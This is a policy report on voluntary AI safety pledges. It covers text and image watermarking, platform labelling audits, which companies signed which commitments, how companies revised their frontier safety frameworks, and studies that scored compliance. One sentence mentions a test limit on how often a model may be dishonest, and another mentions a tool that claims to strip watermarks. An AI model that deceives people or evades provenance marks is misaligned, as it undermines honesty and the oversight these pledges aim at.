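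A watermark is part of the content. In an image, it can be a pattern of tiny pixel changes that people don't notice but a detector can find. Google's version is called SynthID. Watermarks survive more changes than C2PA records do, though heavy editing can destroy them. Someone could also copy a watermark from one picture to another, though this is difficult, and make a real photograph look fake. The two techniques work best together, because a watermark can contain a pointer to the signed record, which helps to recover the record if someone strips it.

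Text has no pixels to adjust, so the watermark has to influence the choice of words. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe how SynthID-Text does this. A simplified version works as follows:

1. The model draws two candidates for the next word.
2. A secret key gives each candidate a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin.
3. The model keeps a candidate with a 1 if there is one.
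4. A detector with the same key counts the 1s.

In 400 words of unmarked text, about 200 would have a 1. If the two candidates always differ, the marked text would have about 300, which is very unlikely by chance. But when one next word is far more likely than any other, both candidates are usually the same and the key can't affect the choice, so the method works poorly on computer code and short factual answers. Light editing leaves most of the signal, while paraphrasing or translation can remove it.

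Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three points and had no measurable effect on the other's, but the detector did little better than chance.

Marks can also raise privacy concerns. Under both the White House and G7 texts, provenance data "need not" identify the user, so a company may still include that information. The published SynthID-Text method embeds nothing about users, but a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by finding which key matches. Outsiders could not tell that it was doing this.

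### The elections accord

The accord that technology companies signed in Munich in February 2024 was narrower than the other pledges because it dealt only with deceptive AI content about elections, such as a fake recording of a candidate or false information about where to vote. Unlike the three main texts, it covered the distribution of content as well as its generation, so it also applied to companies with social or publishing platforms. These companies would seek to detect deceptive election content and respond to it, for instance by reading the marks that AI companies had attached.

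The accord also named C2PA and SynthID as examples of suitable techniques, and it applied to public models whether or not they were at the frontier. But it excluded models meant for research or mainly for business customers, and its wording on marking content was weak. In the Munich Security Conference's copy, companies commit to "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic content.

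The number of signatories later rose from 20 to 27. A year after the signing, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the US policy institute the Brennan Center, assessed what the companies had reported about the accord's eight commitments. It used their answers to a senator's letter, updates on the accord's website and replies to the Center's own questions. The senator heard from 85% of the companies, but only 12 of the 27 answered the Center. Across the three rounds of reporting, companies addressed 66.4% of the commitments on average.

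That figure measures how much companies reported, and the Brennan Center accepted their claims without checking them. The accord had no agreed measures of progress and didn't provide for independent audits. Some answers were specific, such as Google's account of a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't describe any particular measures.

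### How often the marks exist, and how often people see them

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) provides the best count of systems that mark images when they generate them. The researchers generated at least two images with each of 50 widely used systems, including one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake, and examined the files and the companies' documentation.

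Of the 50 systems studied, 19 (38%) added machine-readable marks to their images, although five of these marked only some images. Twelve used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used invisible watermarks (one used both). Only four systems (8%) always put a visible label on the image. Another five added one unless the user switched it off or paid, which brings the total to 18%.

Companies that ran their own models were much more likely to mark their output (eight of ten did) than apps built on other companies' models, many of which had no mark even where the original developer offered one. This limits what a pledge by a few leading developers can achieve, especially with open-weight models, because whoever runs the model decides whether to keep the watermarking step.

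The leading companies have since begun marking their content more thoroughly. In tests for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), images from OpenAI, Google and Runway carried both C2PA data and SynthID, while Meta's image had only an ordinary metadata tag. The White House commitment lets companies choose their method, so this doesn't prove that Meta broke it. Meta says it uses its own invisible watermark, but when Rijsbosch and colleagues did their study, the company hadn't shared the model needed to detect that watermark.

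Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication on digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%, and Google and Meta often did not label content made with their own tools.

A second audit, of more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, found some improvement. The results are in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*:

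| Platform, March 2026 | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Some of these failures began with the generators. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, but that Meta didn't seem to attach C2PA data for other platforms to read. Meta owns Instagram, though, so a lack of coordination between companies can't fully explain Instagram's result.

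David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on AI transparency, told Indicator that the audit confirmed that these companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". This criticism of the platforms is fair, since all of them had promised to label AI content. It applies less clearly to the White House commitments, because a company can keep item 5 even if its marks go unread. Wang and colleagues gave companies an average score of 92% on this item, based on the companies' disclosures, but for the same reason the score is weak evidence of how often people see a label.

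### What has become law

China's rules took effect first, on 1 September 2025. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) cover text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes. Companies must put a hidden label in each file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. For some services, they must also add a visible or audible label. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

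Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform detects other signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. The measures also ban maliciously removing labels and supplying tools to do so. However, a user can ask for a copy without the visible label, as long as the provider explains the user's duties and keeps records for at least six months.

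Companies had to change their products to comply with China's labelling rules. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reports that Zhipu's chatbot began to display an "AI-generated" notice and to add a disclaimer to copied text. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments, but those don't cover the labelling of text.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose it. Publishers of some AI-written text on matters of public interest must also disclose its use, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million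 or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes.

A voluntary code explains how to comply with Article 50. It generally requires several layers of marking, whereas the White House text accepts a single method. By 18 November, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). Adobe, Amazon, Apple and xAI weren't on the list, although each had signed the White House or Seoul commitments. These four must still comply with Article 50 and have to show that their own methods are adequate.

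| Text | Content | Platforms | Detection tool | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House item 5 | Sound and images | Not mentioned | Promised | Only systems introduced after the watermark; obvious fakes exempt |
| Hiroshima action 7 | All AI-generated content | Not mentioned | Developers should "endeavor" to build one | "where technically feasible" |
| Seoul commitments | Sound and images | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Frontier models only |
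| Elections accord | Realistic sound, images and video | Seek to detect deceptive election content | Optional | Steps ran only through 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Sound, images, video and text | No general duty to read marks | Required | "as far as this is technically feasible"; standard editing exempt |
| Chinese measures | Text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes | Must check files and add labels | Not mentioned | Copies without visible labels on request |

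Both laws are stricter than the pledges. They cover text, they apply to weak models as well as frontier ones, and authorities can enforce them. The Chinese measures also cover the platforms, where Indicator found that most of the labels went missing. Like the Hiroshima code, the EU law makes allowance for what is technically feasible.

The clearest change since August 2026 is in the labelling of text. Anthropic announced that month that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark its text, with no way for users to turn this off. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and a tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than ten thousand stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't reduce quality or identify anyone. Nemecek and colleagues found that outsiders couldn't verify either claim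 for Claude itself, because Anthropic hadn't released matching texts with and without the watermark or details of how it manages its keys.

Detection tools have been slower to arrive. The EU law and a California law that took effect on the same day both require AI companies to offer a public detector, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors at 13 companies that month. Compliance Week reports that seven had none for the public, and that only one of the existing detectors recognised every test image from its own company's generator. The EU gives older systems more time to comply, which may excuse some of the gaps. But the White House signatories promised such tools in 2023, and a detector that misses its own company's images would fulfil that promise poorly.

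## Which companies signed which pledges

Companies could sign only two of the four main pledges, the White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, and 26 have signed at least one of them. The only record for the Bletchley testing statement is of who attended the session. Nobody signs the Hiroshima code, but since February 2025 organisations have been able to report to the OECD on how they apply it.

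The table gives the date of each signature and has separate columns for attendance and reporting. Amazon includes Amazon Web Services, the part of the company that attended the Bletchley summit, and Google includes Google DeepMind. The last column comes from the OECD's list of submissions as of 30 November 2026.

| Company | Based in | Signed White House commitments | Attended Bletchley testing session | Signed Seoul commitments | Filed Hiroshima report |
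|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | US | July 2023 | Yes | May 2024 | 2025 |
| Anthropic | US | July 2023 | Yes | May 2024 | 2025, 2026 |
| Google | US | July 2023 | Yes | May 2024 | 2025, probably 2026 |
| Inflection AI | US | July 2023 | Yes | May 2024 | – |
| Meta | US | July 2023 | Yes | May 2024 | – |
| Microsoft | US | July 2023 | Yes | May 2024 | 2025, 2026 |
| OpenAI | US | July 2023 | Yes | May 2024 | 2025, 2026 |
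| Cohere | Canada | September 2023 | – | May 2024 | 2026 |
| IBM | US | September 2023 | – | May 2024 | – |
| Nvidia | US | September 2023 | – | February 2025 | – |
| Adobe | US | September 2023 | – | – | – |
| Palantir | US | September 2023 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | US | September 2023 | – | – | 2025, 2026 |
| Scale AI | US | September 2023 | – | – | – |
| Stability AI | UK | September 2023 | – | – | – |
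| Apple | US | July 2024 | – | – | – |
| Mistral AI | France | – | Yes | May 2024 | – |
| xAI | US | – | Yes | May 2024 | – |
| G42 | UAE | – | – | May 2024 | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | – | – | May 2024 | – |
| Naver | South Korea | – | – | May 2024 | – |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | – | – | May 2024 | – |
| Zhipu | China | – | – | May 2024 | – |
| Magic | US | – | – | February 2025 | – |
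| MiniMax | China | – | – | February 2025 | – |
| 01.AI | China | – | – | February 2025 | – |

Two American rows in the OECD's list, one from 2025 and one from 2026, have no name. The 2025 row must be Google's, because the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025) includes Google among the first 19 organisations to file. The 2026 row is presumably Google's too.

### How far the lists overlap

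Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments and twenty signed the Seoul commitments. Ten signed both, so 26 companies signed at least one. Six signed only the White House commitments, and ten signed only the Seoul commitments.

All nine companies at the Bletchley session later signed the Seoul commitments. Seven of them were the seven companies that Biden convened in July 2023 to sign the White House commitments, and the other two were Mistral and xAI. The British organisers probably started from the American list and added to it, since the UK had asked the same seven companies for their safety policies a few weeks before the summit.

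Companies attended the Bletchley summit, but only countries agreed to its Declaration. Infosecurity Magazine incorrectly reported in May 2024 that eight of the 16 Seoul companies had agreed in the Declaration to deepen access to their models. The chair's statement on testing names nine of those 16 companies.

By the end of November 2026, just over 40 organisations had filed 60 Hiroshima reports, but only seven of those organisations are in the table above. All seven signed the White House commitments, and none of the ten companies that signed only the Seoul text has filed. Five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) appear in all four columns. Mistral was among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to file under a revised version of the reporting framework (OECD, 2026), but it had not filed six months later.

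Filing a report is also a weaker act than signing. The OECD publishes the reports without checking them, and says that taking part doesn't certify that an organisation complies with the code. Anyone who develops, provides or uses advanced AI can file. Filers include a South Korean preparatory school and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, but Meta and xAI have never filed. A long list of filers is therefore poor evidence that the leading developers follow the code.

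### What the companies sell

Business models explain much of the difference between the two lists of signatories. None of the six companies that signed only at the White House was competing to build the strongest general-purpose model. Adobe sells creative software, Salesforce and Palantir sell software to organisations, Scale AI prepares training data, and Stability AI is best known for image generators. Wang and colleagues note that Apple joined after launching Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices.

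Signing the Seoul commitments would have required companies such as Adobe and Salesforce to publish a framework for managing severe risks in frontier models, even though they didn't make such models. The White House commitments suited them better because that text also covers watermarks, research on bias and public education.

The White House text fits some of its signatories badly. Wang and colleagues, who also found that earlier signatories tended to score higher, argue that it was a mistake to ask companies in different parts of the supply chain to make the same promises. Their example is the promise to protect model weights, which means little to a company that mostly doesn't develop models. They recommend writing commitments for a particular company or for one layer of the supply chain. But each group of companies would then negotiate its own text, and a government would find it harder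 to announce all the texts as one agreement.

Business models do not explain every company's decision. Nvidia and Samsung, both best known for hardware, signed the Seoul commitments. MLex noted the similarity between the two companies when Nvidia joined in February 2025. Apple, which had already signed the White House text, could have joined on the same day but did not.

### Where the companies are based

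Fourteen of the 16 companies on the White House list have their headquarters in the United States. The exceptions are Cohere, which is Canadian, and Stability AI, which is British. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) nevertheless calls the 15 companies that signed before Apple "leading U.S. AI companies".

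Eight of the ten companies that signed only the Seoul text are based outside the United States. The other two are Magic, a start-up working on automated coding and research, and xAI, which Elon Musk launched in the same month as the White House announcement. xAI could have joined the White House's second round that September, and its absence is harder to explain than a French or Korean company's.

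Host governments seem to be best at recruiting companies from their own countries. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, and two Korean companies signed. The pattern is clearer in the Hiroshima reports. Japan led the G7 when it wrote the code, and eleven Japanese organisations have filed reports, although no Japanese company signed either of the other texts. No French organisation filed in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched the revised framework in Paris. The revision was also meant to make reporting easier for small companies, which may explain some of the increase.

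If this is right, a missing signature often reflects which government asked for signatures, and is weak evidence that the company objected to the text.

### The Chinese companies outside the Seoul text

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. All three also signed the Chinese safety commitments of December 2024.

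The other 14 of the first 17 companies on the Chinese list have not signed the Seoul text, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, marks DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as "Not Signed". According to Concordia AI, five more companies joined the Chinese commitments in July 2025: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. They mostly sell phones, network equipment or security products, and none has signed the Seoul text.

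The English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's list translates some company names literally. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Xiyu", so a search for the familiar names finds nothing.

The reason so few Chinese companies signed at Seoul is uncertain. Singer doesn't think it was necessarily a lack of interest, since the organisers had approached several of them. He says China tends to launch a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. If the December commitments followed that pattern, they were a step towards signing the Seoul commitments, and Singer hoped more Chinese companies would sign in time for Paris.

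Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, promised to stop at a threshold, but the two that mattered most, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not. DeepSeek had just released a model that made Nvidia's share price fall, and Alibaba's models were among the best that anyone could download. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in MiniMax and Zhipu, according to MLex, but neither investor has made the promise itself.

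It is also unclear how much signing the Seoul commitments has changed what Chinese companies do. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had published a safety framework and was putting it into effect. But the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, finds that Z.ai has no published framework. I would trust the later finding more, because it agrees with AI Frontiers and because METR's comparison of December 2025 doesn't include a framework from Zhipu.

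### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

A second company text came out of the Seoul summit on 22 May 2024, the day after the safety commitments. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) has three themes: responsible development, innovation, and fair access to the benefits of AI. Fourteen companies agreed to it at first:

- six from South Korea: Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom;
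- eight from North America: Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce.

Eight of the Business Pledge's original 14 members had signed the Seoul commitments the day before it launched. The other eight companies that signed the Seoul commitments that May, including Amazon, Meta, Mistral and xAI, did not join the pledge. Cisco joined that August, bringing the membership to 15. Five of the members (Cisco, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom) signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, so they are not in the table above.

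The two Seoul texts contain very different commitments. In the Business Pledge, companies promise internal policies for identifying risks and agree to "consider" the results of outside tests where appropriate. Much of the rest is about economic growth. Signatories promise to work with small companies and start-ups, train people, bring AI into traditional industries, and launch services that make daily life more convenient. The pledge does not set thresholds, require companies to publish a safety framework by a given date, or specify when they must hold back a model.

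They also commit to "sustaining our investment in developing state-of-the-art AI models". Eight companies promised on Tuesday not to develop a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, and on Wednesday to keep funding advanced models. The promises create opposing pressures on development, but they are compatible, since a company can drop one dangerous model and fund others.

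The Business Pledge is broader in a few respects. It isn't limited to frontier models, it refers to disinformation, and companies promise to "monitor and respond to AI safety incidents", which the Seoul commitments never mention.

Members of the Business Pledge "recognize" the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima code and a United Nations resolution, and say they will work to ensure responsible development "in line with these initiatives". Such a general phrase could hardly oblige a company that never signed the Seoul commitments, such as SK Telecom, to set thresholds. At most, a critic could quote it if the company did something that plainly contradicted the Seoul text. The similar names are easy to confuse, so a statement that Adobe "signed the Seoul pledge" could mislead readers, because Adobe signed the Business Pledge but not the safety commitments.

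### Signatories that changed course

Inflection AI signed the Seoul text in May 2024, two months after Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. By then the company had turned from its consumer chatbot to selling AI services to businesses. In a statement that the UK government published on the day of the signing, Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" at the French summit. Inflection isn't among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared at the end of 2025.

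Most of the Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, so a company that stops building such models can meet them without taking any action. Whether Inflection still had to publish a framework is therefore debatable. Its White House commitments cover somewhat more, since three of them apply however weak a company's models are.

Anthropic loosened its policy while continuing to compete in AI development, and so did other signatories. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line.

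None of this has changed the official list. The log on the UK government's page for the Seoul commitments records additions in February 2025 and no removals. The list also still uses the name xAI for the company now called SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). It shows when a company agreed to the text, but not whether the company still intends to follow it.

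### Leading developers outside the pledges in 2026

Seven of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 had signed the Seoul commitments. The other two, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed only the Chinese ones.

Moonshot, which the index doesn't grade, is on none of these lists. It was still missing from the Chinese list after the July 2025 additions, and it has filed no Hiroshima report. Yet it is now one of the strongest developers in China. Gordon (2026) compared its July model with Anthropic's Fable in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*.

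The omission was already visible in January 2025, when Singer wrote that most makers of powerful generative models had signed either the Seoul or the Chinese text. In the same article, he named Moonshot as a company whose model could compete with OpenAI's o1.

The British and American government testing bodies jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3, even though Moonshot had not signed (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They did so after the model's release on 16 July but before the planned release of its weights. The public already had access to the model by then, and Moonshot had not promised in any of these texts to withhold the weights if the testers found the model too dangerous.

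## Monitoring, review and expiry

None of the four main pledges names anyone to check that companies keep their promises. The G7 promised to work on monitoring tools and later produced one. The Seoul commitments set a single deadline, and only the White House text includes a condition for ending its commitments.

| Text | Checking | Updating | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | No monitor | No review date | When regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force |
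| Hiroshima code | Governments will propose monitoring tools | "Living document", updated "as necessary" | None stated |
| Bletchley testing statement | No monitor | A "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice | None stated |
| Seoul commitments | Companies report on themselves | Framework due by February 2025; later changes allowed with published reasons | None stated |

The White House text is vague about when the commitments end. Companies "intend" to keep them until the regulations arrive, and nobody is responsible for deciding when that has happened. The G7 also treated its code as a stopgap, asking organisations to follow the eleven actions "while governments develop" more lasting rules, but it doesn't explain what happens to the code afterwards. In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, companies promise to keep reviewing their internal governance, with no set interval and no second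 deadline after the French summit.

### The OECD reports

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD ran a pilot, then opened its reporting framework on 7 February 2025, 15 months after the G7 adopted the code. Organisations answer a standard set of questions online, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

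The standard questions are the main advantage over the Seoul commitments, which let each company design its own document. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports that Sara Hooker, then at Cohere, made this point at the Paris summit and also doubted how actionable voluntary commitments would be in the long run. Peter Sarlin of Silo AI complained that such schemes give developers one more thing to spend time on.

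The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and the first round came to 25, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Another 35 followed in 2026, up to 30 November, 31 of them on 2 October. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports every year. Sixteen of the 25 reports from 2025 have a successor from the same organisation in 2026, if both unnamed American entries are Google's. SoftBank and Amazon are among the organisations that haven't filed again, though Amazon's first report dates only from the end of October 2025.

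The second round used a new version of the questions, which the OECD launched in May 2026. This version has separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or only use AI, and it covers AI agents, which the 2023 code does not mention. The OECD named 55 organisations that had pledged to report under the new version, and about 20 of them had done so six months later.

Companies write their own reports and the OECD doesn't check them, so a false or flattering answer stays on the website unless an outsider compares it with what the company did. The reports make that comparison easier by putting companies' claims on record in a form that others can compare across companies. But a company that never files a report faces no consequence, and the code has no list of signatories to follow up with.

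### The Seoul deadline and what followed

The Seoul deadline seems to have had some effect. According to the dates collected in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), ten of the 20 signatories had published a framework when the Paris summit closed on 11 February 2025. Five of the ten (Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere) had done so in the previous nine days. xAI had only a draft, which it replaced with a full version in August. Nvidia, which had signed on 7 February, published its framework ten days later.

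By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a frontier safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are partial cases, since IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both would raise the total to 14, but neither document is quite what the Seoul text asked for.

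The number was still 12 when Zhu wrote in September 2026. Companies that already had frameworks were revising them, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) connects some of these revisions to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. Publishing a framework also demands little of a company. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that vague wording often makes it hard to determine whether a company has followed its framework.

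Zhu's study is in effect a test of the Seoul clause that lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks, commitment by commitment, and then looked at what each company had told readers about the revision. In the eight revisions that came with some explanation, there were 392 changes of substance:

- for 36%, the explanation made clear what had changed and in which direction;
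- for 34%, it only pointed to the general area, or left out the direction;
- for 30%, it didn't mention the change at all.

Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere, and companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. These figures are approximate. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the reliability checks. Their codes often differed from Zhu's final ones on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part.

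Most of these revisions probably still satisfy the Seoul clause, which asks for reasons and not for a list of edits. Two cases are harder to defend:

- **xAI** revised its framework four times without any explanation that Zhu could find. The first revision changed almost nothing, but the one of June 2026 made 44 changes of substance. An earlier version had required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test before release. The new version replaced that limit with general criteria.
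- **Meta** replaced its framework in March 2025 with an altered file under the same version number. The original covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, as the Seoul definition does. Meta deleted "match or", so a model that only equalled its best rivals was no longer covered.

Newer rules are stricter about revisions. Zhu notes that California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's code of practice requires a review at least every 12 months and a list of changes, and the EU's AI Office must receive each update within five business days. So far, companies have failed to explain changes fully about as often since California's requirement took effect as before, though Zhu had only eight revisions to compare.

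### Whether the White House commitments have expired

Three sets of rules might meet the White House condition. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and, unlike the Seoul text, legally binds them to follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for the most advanced ones. Its code of practice is voluntary, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the same legal duties.

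| White House item | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Partly: catastrophic risks, by the company's own methods | Partly: the same | Mostly: testing required, with four risks always included |
| 2. Sharing information on risks | Partly: incidents, to the state | Partly: incidents, to the state | Partly: incidents and model reports, to the AI Office |
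| 3. Protecting model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | No | No | No |
| 5. Marking AI-generated content | No, but a separate California law does | No | Yes, under Article 50 |
| 6. Public reports on models | Partly: catastrophic risks, not bias | Partly: the same | Partly: full reports go to the AI Office |
| 7. Research on risks to society | No | No | No |
| 8. AI for great challenges | No | No | No |

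The laws require more than the White House commitments on some points. According to Zhang and colleagues, California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Item 2 has no deadlines and doesn't mention incidents. But its one firm promise was to join a forum with other companies, which none of these laws requires.

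Under the EU code, companies must always manage four risks, according to a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Bias isn't one of them, and the two state laws deal only with catastrophic risk. A company could therefore follow all three sets of rules and still stop the testing for discrimination that the White House signatories promised under item 1.

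The laws also cover fewer models than the July 2023 text, if that text's coverage is still measured against GPT-4. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has written that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53's threshold. For those models, the White House promise to publish a report on each significant release still adds to what California's law requires.

No federal law fills the gaps. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists two federal proposals: a discussion draft from June 2026 and the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July. The Act would require licensed outside organisations to assess large developers every six months. Neither proposal had become law by December 2026. The June 2026 executive order on government testing is voluntary as written and covers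 at most part of item 1.

A company could still argue that the condition has been met. The clause uses the word "substantially", so not every item needs a law. No legislature is likely to order companies to work on climate change or cancer, so the commitments might never end if items 7 and 8 had to be covered. The regulations also don't have to be federal, or even American. OpenAI or Google could point to SB 53, California's labelling law and the EU rules, which together at least partly cover five of the eight items.

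That argument falls short for now. Two of the five items have a clear legal equivalent, and the coverage of the other three leaves out bias or the sharing of information between companies. No law requires item 4, on rewards for outsiders, although it is an ordinary security practice that a law could easily require. The preface to the July text also points towards national legislation, since it says the administration will "pursue bipartisan legislation" in America. The clause refers to the commitments as a whole, so a company can't drop item 3 just because the law now protects model weights. All eight commitments are therefore better read as still in effect in December 2026, at least on paper.

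The Seoul text would come closer to passing the same test, although it has no expiry clause. It mainly asked companies to publish a framework with thresholds, and SB 53 and the EU code both require one, as METR shows by quoting them. In a passage that *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, California's legislators gave as a reason for acting that leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The laws do not include the Seoul promise to stop. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that companies can revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, and under SB 53 they can still rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version and justify it.

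Illinois has gone furthest on monitoring. Kalkar and colleagues report that, from 2028, its SB 315 will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits of catastrophic risk. None of the four pledges provides for any audit.

### No formal ending or renewal

No government has formally ended or renewed any of the four pledges. The White House commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, and the UK government still lists the Seoul signatories online. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments shifted their focus from frontier risks to the opportunities of AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute concluded that the commitments remained in place for the 20 signatories but that their future was uncertain.

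The OECD's relaunch of its reporting framework under the French G7 presidency is the closest thing to a renewal, but it renewed only the monitoring, not the code itself. Chinese organisers went further with their own text, revising and reissuing it in July 2025. Among the smaller pledges, the elections accord included an end date, and its steps expired at the end of 2024.

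## Studies that scored companies against their pledges

No official body monitors the commitments, so outsiders have done most of the checking, usually by scoring what companies publish. The most detailed of these studies, released in August 2025 by Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, covers the White House commitments. They found public evidence for about 53% of what the 16 signatories had promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

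### How the White House study works

The commitments don't specify how much a company must do to keep them, so Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage quoted from the text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

The researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as model reports, blog posts and safety frameworks. Then, for every company and indicator, they ran a query through Perplexity, an AI search service, and read the pages it linked to. They counted only what companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the four researchers scored everything separately, and all four then settled the disagreements.

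A company gets a 1 if its documents show that it did what the indicator describes. A 0 can mean that the company did nothing, or that it acted but didn't publish enough to show it. Only the commitment on public reports obliges companies to publish anything, so a low score on the others doesn't prove that a company broke them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that made such public promises should publish evidence that they kept them.

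They also judged each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, whether or not the commitments covered that model. For Microsoft, they used Phi-4, a small model that was probably less powerful overall than GPT-4. If so, the July 2023 text Microsoft signed didn't require it to red-team Phi-4.

| White House item | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| 2. Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
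| 3. Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| 5. Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| 6. Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| 8. AI for great challenges | 3 | 35% |

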